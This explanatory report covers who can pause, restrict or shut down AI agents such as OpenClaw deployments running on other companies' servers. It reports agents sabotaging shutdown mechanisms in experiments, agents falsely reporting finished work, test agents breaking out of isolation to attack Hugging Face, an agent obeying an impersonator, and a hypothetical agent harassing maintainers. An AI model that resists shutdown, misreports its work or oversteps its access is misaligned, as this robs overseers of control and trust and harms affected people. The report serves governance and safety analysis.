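# Who can pause, restrict or shut down AI agents that run on third-party platforms

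## Agents that run on other companies' systems

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks with tools and little human involvement. An agent may keep reading mail, editing code and posting on websites for weeks after its last instruction, whereas a chatbot answers when somebody types a question. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and can change or end its task. Operators often own little of what their agents depend on. They may rent a server from one company, use another company's model over the internet, and give the agent accounts on the sites of several more.

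When an agent that runs on other companies' systems does harm, it may be unclear who can intervene. Suppose a code-sharing site finds one account posting abuse at its users day and night. The site's staff can inspect the account and close it. The server behind the account belongs to a second company, whose staff can see only that a paying customer's machine is running. A third company runs the model and receives the agent's requests among a great many others. Each company controls one part of the agent, but none of them started it, and whoever did may be impossible to find. In principle, somebody could pause the agent (suspend it but keep its state so that it can resume), restrict it (remove some of its permissions while it keeps running) or shut it down (end the operation and prevent a restart).

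### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw, a free program that spread quickly in early 2026, introduced many people to this arrangement. The programmer Peter Steinberger wrote it in 2025 as a weekend experiment, and its earlier names were Clawdbot and Moltbot. It connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging services, persistent memory, tools and a schedule. Users can message the agent from a chat app and ask it to answer routine email or run a program every morning.

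In February 2026, Steinberger announced in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the same day that OpenAI would keep supporting the project, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, lists the investor Dave Morin as the foundation's chairperson. The foundation's independence is debatable. OpenClaw's post introducing it describes it as a neutral steward, but also lists OpenAI as a major donor and says that Steinberger, now an OpenAI employee, still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones". Other companies have since joined, including the software firm Red Hat, whose sponsorship Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat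 sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*.

The foundation publishes OpenClaw under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, run and alter the program, but it does not run the copies. Its post describes the arrangement as "Your agent, your machine, your rules". Someone affected by a particular agent could complain to the foundation, but the foundation did not start that agent and may have no record of who did.

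Nobody has a firm count of the copies. The foundation claims 4.5 million new ones a week but doesn't explain how it counts them. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* reports that SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' computer security, found at least 220,000 copies that users had mistakenly left exposed to the internet. The second figure is more useful because an outside firm measured it, but it covers only badly configured copies.

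The "machine" in the foundation's slogan is often rented. As eden123 (2026) points out in the tutorial *Day 4｜不用每次都叫它*, a scheduled task runs only while the program and its computer are switched on, so a laptop that sleeps at night is unsuitable for an agent that should work around the clock. Privacy is another reason to rent. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default reach every file and password, whereas on a separate machine the user chooses what to hand over. The documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, released in October 2026, has installation guides for Microsoft's, Google's and Oracle's clouds, for cheaper server firms such as Hetzner and DigitalOcean, for platforms such as Fly.io, Railway and Cloudflare, and for the Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. The agent's host is whichever company or network owns the computers on which the program runs.

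Moltbook, one of the sites where these agents post, is a discussion site like Reddit, with communities, posts, comments and votes, but software does the posting. It opened at the end of January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. After the sale, the site added terms that make users solely responsible for what their agents do. Meta owns the site and its database, but this does not mean it owns or runs the agents, which run on their operators' computers or servers and send messages to the site.

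### From a model's output to another company's site

The parts of a deployment are easiest to see by following one comment on its way to Moltbook.

An agent set up to keep running on a schedule or in response to events, without a person starting each task, is a self-operating deployment. OpenClaw, for example, has a function called the heartbeat, which by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a standing checklist. If nothing needs attention, the round ends silently. Separate scheduled tasks, known as cron jobs, run at fixed times. According to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), a study of Moltbook by the Brazilian magazine Exame, the site's own documentation recommends that agents return every 30 minutes to read the feed, answer comments and vote. The host can also supply the scheduler. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes one that stores tasks in a database.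 The tasks survive a restart of the agent and can do anything that a user's message could trigger.

The agent program is ordinary software that calls the model, keeps the memory and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. In OpenClaw, a single long-running process called the gateway connects the model with the memory, the tools and the messaging services. When the timer goes off, the program assembles a prompt from several text files: the agent's operating instructions, a description of its persona, notes on its user and a selection from its memory. It then adds any new material, in this case the latest posts on Moltbook.

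An OpenClaw agent's memory is stored outside the model, in files on the host's disk that a person can open and edit. The program copies passages from these files into the prompts it sends to the model. *Core concepts*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, warns users that their notes are therefore not private from the company that runs the model. OpenClaw also lets the agent rewrite these files, including its operating instructions, so after several months those instructions may differ a good deal from what the operator wrote.

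The agent program then sends the prompt to the model provider, the company that runs the model, and gets text back. The text might contain a draft comment and a request to post it, in a format the program recognises. Nothing has happened on Moltbook yet, and the model has no connection of its own to the site. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the software around the model into a "harness", which turns the model's outputs into actions and the results back into inputs, and a "scaffold", which gives the model access to tools and memory. The agent program includes both.

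A deployment can use more than one model provider. *Architecture Overview*, from the same unofficial guide, lists "provider fallback" among the functions of the component that assembles prompts and routes them to a model, so the program can switch to another source when the first fails. That source may be an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with enough hardware can run and nobody can recall.

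To post the comment, the program needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets it use an account. Moltbook issues an access key when an agent registers. The program sends the text with the key. Before publishing the comment, Moltbook may require the program to solve a puzzle meant to be easy for software and hard for people. The program includes the site's reply in the next prompt, and the loop of planning, acting and observing begins again. Moltbook is the service platform here, meaning the site or service on which the agent acts. A code repository, a shop or a payment company could also be the service platform, and a single agent may use all of them.

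*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents a real deployment in which other parties supplied nearly every part. The research team ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had a virtual machine (a rented share of a larger computer) at Fly.io. Some agents used Claude Opus, Anthropic's commercial model, and others used the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The agents talked to people on Discord, a chat service, and had their own ProtonMail email accounts. The research team controlled the agents' configuration and the rented machines, and could revoke permissions. An outsider who received an unwelcome email from one of the agents would have seen a ProtonMail address.

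In early 2026, the agents depended on people more than their design suggests. Most of their actions in that study began with a human message. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. Partway through the study, a new version of OpenClaw fixed some of the faults, but the agents showed no more initiative. Exame's more recent data show heavier automation. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in its Moltbook sample from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the site's first phase, and three of the accounts it examined posted at regular intervals of about three minutes. This is good evidence that machines were posting on timers, but, as Exame cautions, it does not show that they chose their own subjects. A person behind each account may still have chosen the task and been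 able to end it.

### When no operator can be reached

Responsibility is clearest when a company runs its own agent for its own purposes, because that company has both the authority and the means to stop the agent if it misbehaves. Reid and colleagues call the corresponding arrangement for groups of agents "singular governance", in which one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. Some commercial products also bring the technical parts under one company. In June 2026, Anthropic added scheduling and a credential store to its own agent service in a public beta, so the model provider also runs the schedules and holds the credentials (Tech Times, *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults*, 2026).

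Reid and colleagues contrast singular governance with shared environments, where several organisations agree on rules, and with open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Their scheme sorts deployments by the rules that agents have in common, not by whether a particular agent has an operator who can be reached. An agent on the open internet may, for example, belong to a well-known bank that would switch it off within minutes of a phone call. Reid and colleagues also limit their analysis to interactions in which an organisation governs at least one of the agents. Stopping an agent is harder when nobody can contact its operator, or when contacting the operator doesn't help. There are four such cases, and they should be kept separate because each lacks a different thing needed to stop the agent.

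**Unknown operators.** In these cases, somebody could stop the agent today, but the people it harms do not know who. On 1 October 2026, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were listed as verified and linked to a human. That leaves about 2.7 million without a confirmed link. This figure overstates the problem in one respect, because it counts registered rather than active accounts, and many may never post again. It also leaves out verified agents whose operators may still be unknown. To claim an agent, a person confirms an email address and publishes a code on X, which links the agent to those two accounts but not necessarily to a name.

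**Absent operators.** An orphaned deployment is an agent that keeps running after everyone who could direct it has left or lost access. The employee who configured it may have changed jobs, or the only person with the password may have died. A former operator may be easy to identify and eager to help but unable to log in. The agent's heartbeat still fires every half hour, whether or not anyone reads the results, as long as the machine stays on and the bills get paid. In Shapira and colleagues' experience, people repeatedly had to install missing software and restart failed jobs, which gives some reason to doubt that an OpenClaw agent of early 2026 would have lasted long unattended. This limit weakens as the software becomes more reliable.

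**Plural operators.** Several people may pay for an agent or give it instructions, with none having the right to decide for the rest. Unlike a company, a loose group of contributors may have no managers and no single body that outsiders can deal with. OpenClaw was not built around such groups. Mazouchi (2026), in a guide to OpenClaw's architecture as of mid-2026, describes its trust model as single-operator, with the person who hosts the agent as its trusted owner. By October the official documentation had pages on team set-up and on identity and roles, so the project has at least begun to provide for more than one user.

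Shapira and colleagues found a related weakness. They distinguish an agent's owner, who has administrative control, from "non-owners", who can only talk to it. They record agents that followed non-owners' instructions and a case in which someone impersonated the owner. If an agent cannot reliably tell its one owner from a stranger, there is little reason to trust it to recognize whether a message to stop, or to continue, comes from one of many owners.

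An agent may have **no operator by design** because whoever launched it deliberately kept no way to direct or stop it. For instance, they may have placed it on decentralised hosting, where many independently owned machines run it under a common protocol. Such an agent can look like an orphan from outside, but an orphan's operator lost control by accident, and someone may be able to restore control, for example by resetting a forgotten password. Here the launcher intended to leave no control to restore, so even a well-known launcher may be unable to stop the agent. An ordinary OpenClaw deployment does have an operator, even when the agent has rewritten its own instructions, because the owner can still edit the files or turn off the machine.

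A real deployment can combine these conditions. For example, a group may not know that its only administrator has lost access, or an unknown operator may turn out to be several people who disagree.

### An imaginary case: the maintenance agent

In a hypothetical case, forty contributors to a set of open-source programs pay into a common fund for an agent that helps maintain the programs. The agent sorts bug reports, proposes code fixes, and writes to other projects when a bug in their software affects these programs. The contributors have never set up a company and have no written rule on who may change the agent's instructions or shut it down.

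The agent program runs on a server that the fund rents from a hosting company. It activates every 30 minutes. It uses a commercial provider's model but gets access through a reseller, a firm that has an account with the provider and sells use of the model to its own customers. When the reseller's service does not respond, the program switches to an open-weight model.

The agent acts through a code repository account and an email account. A contributor opened both in her own name two years ago and has since left the project. The keys are still on the server and still work.

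In the spring, maintainers of several other projects decline the agent's proposed changes. The agent begins to post hostile comments under their work. It reopens discussions they have closed, emails them several times a day, and publishes a long post accusing one of them by name of incompetence and bad faith. None of the forty asked for any of this, and most of them learn of it from the complaints. The maintainers report the account to the code repository, but the comments continue through the night, with a new batch every half hour.

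## Where an agent can be stopped, and what each stop leaves running

The hostile comments would end if someone froze the maintenance agent's server, took away its permission to post, or deleted its program and closed its accounts. People who call for a "kill switch" may mean any of these, but each leaves something different behind.

### Pausing, restricting and shutting down

| Measure | Actions still waiting | Credentials | Memory | Chance of a restart |
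|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The program carries out nothing more until it resumes | Stay valid | Stays intact | High, since a pause is meant to allow one |
| Restrict | Only actions that need the withdrawn permission fail | Somebody revokes or narrows some of them | Stays intact and keeps growing | The agent never stopped, and gets its full powers back with the permission |
| Shut down | The program's own queue ends with it | Somebody revokes all of them | Somebody archives or deletes it | Low, if no working copy and no valid credential remains |

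None of these measures stops an action that the program has already handed to another company. Suppose an agent has scheduled two emails for nine o'clock, one in its own task list and one with its mail service. If somebody pauses the agent program at eight, the first email stays in the task list, but the mail service still sends the second.

A pause is easy to reverse, so it suits cases where the evidence is thin. But while the agent is paused, mail piles up and deadlines pass. When it resumes, it may skip the tasks it missed or run all of them at once, depending on its scheduler. The agent's keys also stay valid during a pause, so anyone who has copied them can still use its accounts.

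Restricting an agent lets its useful work continue. The maintenance agent could keep sorting bug reports after losing permission to write on other people's projects. The danger is that an agent could switch to another channel, since one that can no longer comment may still be able to send email.

Shutting down an agent is harder to complete than pausing or restricting it. Anyone who has copied the folder with an OpenClaw agent's instructions and memory could start the same agent on another machine. Whoever shuts it down has to stop the running process, delete the scheduled tasks, revoke the keys and ask who else has a copy. Deleting the memory files straight away is usually a mistake, because they may be the only record of who told the agent to do what.

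Engineers distinguished between kinds of stop long before AI agents existed. In the preprint *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points to machinery standards that separate cutting power immediately from cutting it after a controlled stop. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can kill people, because the running process contains heat and pressure that a sudden stop may release, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Perez sees a similar problem with agents, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions that somebody has to close one by one.

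### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional arrangement as well as a device, and that any such arrangement has to answer four questions:

- What can be halted, at which point, how quickly, and with what harm to others? (He calls this "technical affordances".)
- Who may halt it, under what conditions, and against whose objection? ("Interruption authority".)
- What evidence is enough to justify a halt? ("Epistemic triggers".)
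- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one? ("Epistemic standing".)

His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The button stops the whole machine, anyone present may press it, and a passer-by can see and recognise the danger. Even this arrangement can fail. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders who had the means and permission to stop the escalator walked past him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

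When an agent runs on other companies' systems, the four answers involve different people. The maintainers have the evidence, because they receive the abusive comments, but they cannot reach the server. The host, which can switch the server off, cannot see those comments. The forty contributors have the best claim to decide but no rule for deciding.

Evidence for a stop is also hard to establish because, according to Perez, agents in realistic settings tend to fail by drifting, one reasonable-looking step at a time, until they cross a line. No single step justifies a stop. Rude comments are common on code repositories, for example, but sixty from one account in two days would be unusual. Drift can be detected. In work by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But whoever runs such a monitor has to be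 able to see the agent's steps. The operator can see the whole sequence, while a service platform sees only what happens on its own site and may miss a campaign that moves from comments to email.

### Six sites, and what survives at each

An agent might be able to prevent its own shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez summarises, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was written into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. These situations were contrived, and Perez warns that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate was about 16%.

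Instructing an agent to stop is a weak control. Acting on the agent program is stronger, since a model's refusal to shut down has no effect until the program carries it out. Perez points out that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the program, "whatever the model produces". This holds only while the program can't override those controls. If it can issue itself new keys or rent another server, the model's output can undo the stop.

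Perez lists six places where someone could stop a running agent. He cautions that the list is not exhaustive and that its order is not a shutdown sequence.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model provider | The model produces no further instructions | Earlier instructions, which the program may still carry out |
| Tool interfaces | Operator | The program loses one tool or service | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
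| The program's server | Operator or host | The program stops running | The model, and the option of starting the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with its tool calls already under way |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Someone loses access to the hardware that models run on | Processors already in use, since export controls cover acquiring them and not running them |
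| Power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment goes dark | Everything the agent has done elsewhere, though perhaps not the logs |

The model provider controls two of these sites, which differ mainly in how many people a halt affects. The provider can refuse one customer's requests, which leaves everyone else's service running, or take down the model's servers, which stops every agent and person using them. To cut off only some users, a provider must be able to tell them apart from the rest. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

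Of the six places to stop a single agent, the server running its program is the most effective. Halting the server ends the agent's schedule, model calls and tool use together, whichever model it uses. The host may have to act quickly on copies, though, because an operator who disagrees with the decision can rent a machine from a competitor.

Cutting power or disabling processors is too coarse a way to stop a single agent. A data centre that cut the power to a rack would also interrupt unrelated customers' services, and could destroy logs that investigators need. Researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone renews their authorisation, but letting the authorisation lapse would stop everything running on the processor.

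When agents work as a group, the channel they communicate through is another place to intervene. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, began communicating through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that this channel was a place to intervene and that his six sites omit it. Closing such a channel would separate the agents without stopping any of them.

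### Accounts, payments and domain names

Perez assigns the tool interfaces to the operator, who can delete a key from the agent's files. The service platform that issued the key can also refuse it, even if nobody knows where the agent runs. This makes the account the control point that strangers are most likely to reach, but closing an account on one site doesn't affect the agent's accounts elsewhere.

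Cutting off payment stops an agent more slowly. An operator or a bank can block the card that pays for the server, which prevents new purchases with that card. Machines already running may stay on until the next bill fails and the host's grace period ends. A prepaid reseller will keep answering requests until the balance runs out.

An agent may also depend on a domain name, the readable address that leads other computers to its website or mailbox. The registrar that sold the name can suspend it. Visitors then can't find the site and mail to the address bounces, although other computers may keep using a stored copy of the old entry for some hours. The agent program keeps running and can still post, buy and send requests, because it opens those connections itself and doesn't need a public address.

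Some of these stops can make matters worse. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin RSOC, a cybersecurity centre at the University of Texas, describes an attacker who built an agent from off-the-shelf parts: a DeepSeek model, an open-source agent program called Hermes Agent, a public server offering internet-scanning tools, and the chat service Telegram for sending commands. The attacker sent one instruction and walked away, and the agent went on to choose new targets. Telegram could have closed the attacker's account, but the agent already had its instruction, so closing the account might have removed the only convenient way to call it off. The scanning server's operators could have done more by refusing the agent's requests, which would have taken away one of its tools, at least until it found another.

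### What no halt undoes

Halting an agent at any of the six sites does not remove the effects of what it has already done. These effects, which Perez calls "the blind spot of stop", include messages, orders, payments, calendar entries and changes to databases. A delivered email is in the recipient's mailbox, on a system that the sender's host does not control, and a completed payment can be recovered only through a refund or a reversal.

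Halting an agent prevents its next action but does not undo its earlier ones. Repairing their effects requires new action, often by people who had no part in the halt. Some effects also keep producing others. After the agent stops, a supplier may still ship the goods it ordered, software users may install the faulty code it contributed, and another agent may read its message and act on it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which need days to recover, and the people who depend on them have no other supply in the meantime.

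The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define the phrase, and Perez found no definition in the other laws, standards and company policies he surveyed.

In a process plant, engineers can define a safe state in advance. Sensors measure temperature and pressure, and when a reading crosses a threshold, the safety system opens or closes particular valves. Designers commonly make the plant move towards the same state if it loses power. Everything the safety system needs to measure and control is in one installation, and one operator is responsible for it.

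An agent's unfinished work is spread across several companies' systems. Perez observes that whether the agent is in a safe state depends on which sites somebody stopped and what they preserved at each. It also depends on the task. Halting the maintenance agent between two comments harms no one. Halting an agent that is moving records between databases could lose them if it has deleted the originals but not finished writing the copies. For an agent that watches a patient's readings overnight, being stopped may be the most dangerous state.

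*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a related difficulty in the Act as a whole. The Act rests on the assumptions that people can draw a boundary around an AI system when they deploy it and that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Both assumptions fit an agent poorly if it acquires new accounts and tasks while running. Many agents may also fall outside the safe-state rule, because the Act does not automatically classify agents as high-risk systems. Each operator would probably have to write a usable definition of a safe state for the particular task before the agent starts, stating which transactions to finish, which to cancel, and whom to tell.

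### An agent that stopped for a stranger

Agents can also be too easy to stop. The clearest case comes from an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty researchers tested OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The team ran six agents on two chat servers. Each agent could run any command on its rented machine, and some had administrator rights. The researchers impersonated people, tried to exhaust the agents' resources, and planted instructions in material the agents would read.

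In one case, a stranger changed his display name on the chat service to match the owner's. Perez recounts that the agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. It had inferred who the owner was "primarily from the display name and conversational tone", with no further check. Checking only whether the agent stopped would miss that the real owner lost the files and control of the agent.

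The study documents eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they withstood an attack, for example by declining to help forge an email. Its method works well for finding weaknesses, since one working attack proves that a weakness exists. The study does not measure how often such attacks would work on other agents, and a later version of the software or a different model might do better.

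An agent's report that it has stopped is also poor evidence. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. One agent in a dispute over confidential information had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its email program instead, without reliably checking that the information was gone. Anyone confirming a halt should check which processes are running on the server, or ask the service platform when somebody last used the key.

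Processes can outlast the requests that produced them. Shapira and colleagues list repetitive loops and uncontrolled use of resources among the failures they saw, and OpenClaw's scheduling tools could turn a short task into a permanent one. If a user asks the agent to monitor something for the afternoon, the agent can add a line to its half-hourly checklist or create a scheduled job. Unless somebody sets an end date, OpenClaw will still be running that check next month. Scheduled jobs can also run in their own sessions, so ending the conversation in which the user made the request does not necessarily end the job.

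Perez concludes that a stop command needs authentication, because "a system that obeys whoever plausibly asks can be commandeered as easily as halted". He separates checking who is giving the order from checking whether that person is entitled to give that particular order. Both checks should work independently of the agent, which should not be able to decide whether a valid command applies to it or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. In practice, a server login could do the checking instead of the model, as could ordinary software that verifies a command's cryptographic signature before any text reaches the model. The chat service's fixed account number would at least be harder to copy than a display name.

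Strict checks on who can stop an agent can also prevent a stop that is needed. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. After an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it, the authority put up prominent signs. Requiring one person's key to stop an agent keeps pranksters from stopping it, but nobody can use that route if the key holder has died or left. In practice, a company that can act without the key, such as the host, then has to stop the agent.

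### A bill of $6,531 in a day

In May 2026 an AI agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the roughly 24 hours before its operator shut it down. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 had posted a request on the code site of DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the routing techniques of the real internet. The account described itself as an AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. Lan Tian (2026) recounts the incident from the hobbyists' side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

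*an ai agent burned 6531 on aws to scan* (2026), a blog post about the affair, quotes a message in which the operator says they stopped the agent because of the cost and the charges on the card. The operator planned to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a limit of 100 megabits per second on its scanning. On 10 May somebody claiming to be the same user asked the DN42 mailing list for donations towards the bill.

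According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, the agent ordered five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the deployment hit errors, the agent retried with the same template, and each attempt launched duplicates. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. These details are plausible but need some caution, because Cross mistakes Lan Tian, who was writing about somebody else's agent, for its operator.

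Cross also describes the agent as resisting shutdown, because it kept running while DN42's members tried to distract it and wear it out with nonsense. "Resisting" is too strong a word, since the members could only send the agent text, and the one person with control over it was able to stop it.

A spending cap would have taken effect sooner. The host or another company enforces the cap on an account, outside the agent program, so the model's output cannot override it. At the average rate of spending in this case, the account would have reached a cap of $20 a day in less than five minutes. Cross recommends checking the limit before each purchase, requiring human approval above a certain amount, and setting a daily maximum for each agent.

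The effect of a spending cap depends on what the host does when the agent reaches it. If the host only sends a warning, the agent continues until somebody reads it. If the host refuses new purchases, the agent can't buy more, but the servers it has already rented keep costing money. Only a cap that also suspends those servers ends the spending, and it may interrupt other work that uses the same account. If the host adds up charges only every few hours, a fast agent can spend far more than the cap before the host responds.

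The blog post that quotes the operator argues that the lesson was to have a person watch the agent, not to set a limit. That is fair for an operator who is awake and paying attention, but this operator was reachable and still took about a day to act, and an orphaned agent has nobody to watch it. A cap or a key with an expiry date works even if nobody notices a problem. The DN42 agent mentioned in its first message that its AWS key would expire the following week, which would have cut off its ability to rent servers, but far too late to save the operator's money.

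Neither control would do much to stop abuse by the maintenance agent. Hostile comments cost very little to write, so a sensible budget for useful work would also pay for many of them.

### Stopping the maintenance agent

An agent that posts a batch of comments every half hour will post sixteen more batches if a stop takes eight hours to arrange, and forty-eight if it takes a full day.

**The maintainers under attack** can block the agent's account on their own projects within minutes, but its emails keep coming and it can still write to everyone else. They could also reply and tell it to stop. It might comply, but if it follows instructions from strangers, another stranger could tell it to start again.

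**The code repository's staff** can suspend the account in moments once one of them has read the complaint and decided what to do, but the complaint has to wait in a queue first. Suspension stops new comments across the whole site, though the old ones stay up until somebody removes them. The agent program still runs every thirty minutes. It tries to post, is refused, and adds the refusal to the next prompt, and the model may respond by sending more email. If the repository requires only an email address to sign up, the agent has what it needs to open another account. The email company can also close the mailbox quickly once it reaches the complaint in its own queue.

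**The contributor who left the project** may be the best person to call, because both accounts are in her name. If she answers and can still log in, she can revoke the two keys within minutes, which no one else could do at both companies. The program would keep running on the server, drafting comments it could not deliver and spending the common fund's money.

**Anyone with the login to the server** can stop the program in seconds and delete its scheduled tasks. Some of the forty may not know who has that login. If two of them have it, one can restart what the other has stopped, and the group has no rule for deciding who is right.

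**The host** can switch the machine off just as quickly, which stops the comments, the emails and the use of either model. Its staff can't see the comments, so they need a complaint that connects the repository account to their customer's machine. A maintainer who sees only a username has no obvious way to make that connection. If the host keeps the disk, the agent is only paused, since both keys are still valid and it can resume. If the host wipes the disk, the contributors lose the memory files that might explain why the agent turned hostile.

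**The reseller and the model provider** have little power to stop the agent. If the reseller cuts off the fund's account, the program may treat the refusal as an outage and switch to the open-weight model, and the comments would continue in a slightly different style. The provider sees only the reseller's traffic, so it cannot single out the fund. Blocking the reseller would disrupt all its other customers, and the program would still switch to the open-weight model. Stopping the agent by cutting off its models therefore also requires stopping the machine that runs the open-weight copy. If that machine is the rented server, the decision belongs to the host or whoever holds the login.

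**Whoever manages the common fund** can stop paying for the server, which may then keep running until the end of the billing period and perhaps for some weeks after. Nobody can usefully act through the processors, and cutting the data centre's power to stop one account would also disconnect other customers.

The post accusing a maintainer by name stays online through all of these steps until the site hosting it takes it down.

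## Terms of service and account disabling

When the code repository's staff suspend the maintenance agent's account, they act under the company's terms of service, a contract that account holders accept when they sign up. The terms set out what they may do and how the company may respond if they break the rules, and the company does not need a court's approval to suspend an account.

### Who agrees to the terms

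Terms of service bind a person or a company, not the agent. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since October 2025, are a contract between Anthropic and the person using its Claude models. Under the social network X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, users are "ultimately responsible" for whatever happens through their account, including the actions of any application they have connected to it, even if somebody else wrote it.

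Moltbook revised its terms of service a few days after its sale to Meta. The revised terms, as quoted by Gizmodo, give agents no "legal eligibility" to use the service and hold users responsible for their agents' "actions or omissions". According to Digital Today, the site also set a minimum age of 13 and said it does not guarantee the reliability of anything the agents write.

It is less clear what happens when an agent opens the account and clicks "I agree" itself. The law firm Fenwick warns in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that the user may not be bound if the agent has no power to make contracts on the user's behalf. Fenwick suggests that developers make their agents pause and show the terms to a person, or at least record what they accepted and show it to the user afterwards. Most agents registered on Moltbook have no confirmed link to a human, so Meta might struggle to prove that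 any particular person agreed to be responsible for one of them.

Meta could still close those accounts. A company needs a valid contract to sue someone for breaking it, but it can refuse an access key just by changing a record on its own server. When a company suspends an account, the contract mostly protects the company from the account holder's later complaints.

The repository's contract for the maintenance agent is with the contributor who opened the account and then left. The forty people who pay for the agent have no agreement with the repository for this account. They have no contract with the model provider either, because its customer is the reseller.

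### Triggers, penalties and appeals

Some of X's rules concern content, such as the ban on automated activity that encourages abuse or harassment. Many others concern how an account behaves, which is easier to check. An automated account may reply only to people who have asked for contact or clearly invited it, and only once per interaction. It is not allowed to like posts. Operators need X's written approval before running an AI bot that writes replies. X also tells developers to label the account as automated, name its operator in the profile and link it to an account that a human manages. Automated accounts must use X's official API, the channel through which programs send it requests. Developers who instead automate the ordinary website face a permanent ban.

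If the code repository had a similar rule against uninvited replies, its staff could deal with the maintenance agent quickly. The agent's first uninvited comment would break the rule, so staff wouldn't have to judge whether its criticism of a maintainer was unfair. But the rule would also prohibit uninvited bug fixes, which are what the contributors pay for.

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* and X's *Developer Policy* fill in most of what happens before and after a ban.

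| | Anthropic | X |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Repeated breaches of the usage policy, other breaches of the terms, or opening an account from a place that Anthropic does not serve | Breaches of the general rules or the automation rules, or use of the API for a purpose that X has not approved |
| Penalties | Warning, suspension or termination | Hiding posts from search, slowing or ending API access, or suspending the account and others associated with it |
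| Afterwards | Customers on individual plans whom Anthropic bans for usage violations can still log in to export their data or delete the account | Developers who lose API access must delete all the data they took from X within ten business days |
| Appeal | An online form, open only to someone logged in to the banned account | The automation rules contain no appeal procedure |

A company can also restrict automated accounts as a group, without looking for individual offenders. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that in February 2026 X limited automated replies for developers on its ordinary plans, after bots had flooded popular posts with instant responses. Developers could still automate posts that weren't replies. X exempted public-utility applications and Enterprise customers from the limit.

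Anthropic's appeal form is of little use for an orphaned deployment, because nobody can log in to contest a ban. That does no harm if the agent was posting abuse, but it could be serious if the agent was doing useful work and Anthropic banned it by mistake.

Anthropic sometimes bans accounts by mistake. According to its *System Trust and Reporting*, it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3% of the number appealed.

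Anthropic reversed only about 0.4% of its bans. The share that were mistakes is probably higher, since some people whom Anthropic banned by mistake will have given up or opened another account. The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many bans were mistakes, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Its rise from 3% to 11% may mean that Anthropic made proportionally more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that it became more willing to admit them.

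### Sixty accounts at Belo

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Pato Molina, the firm's chief technology officer according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, posted Anthropic's notice on X. According to the notice, automated systems had detected many signals of usage-policy violations on the account, and Anthropic's staff had then reviewed them. The notice did not specify which part of the policy Belo had broken. To appeal, Belo had to fill in a Google form.

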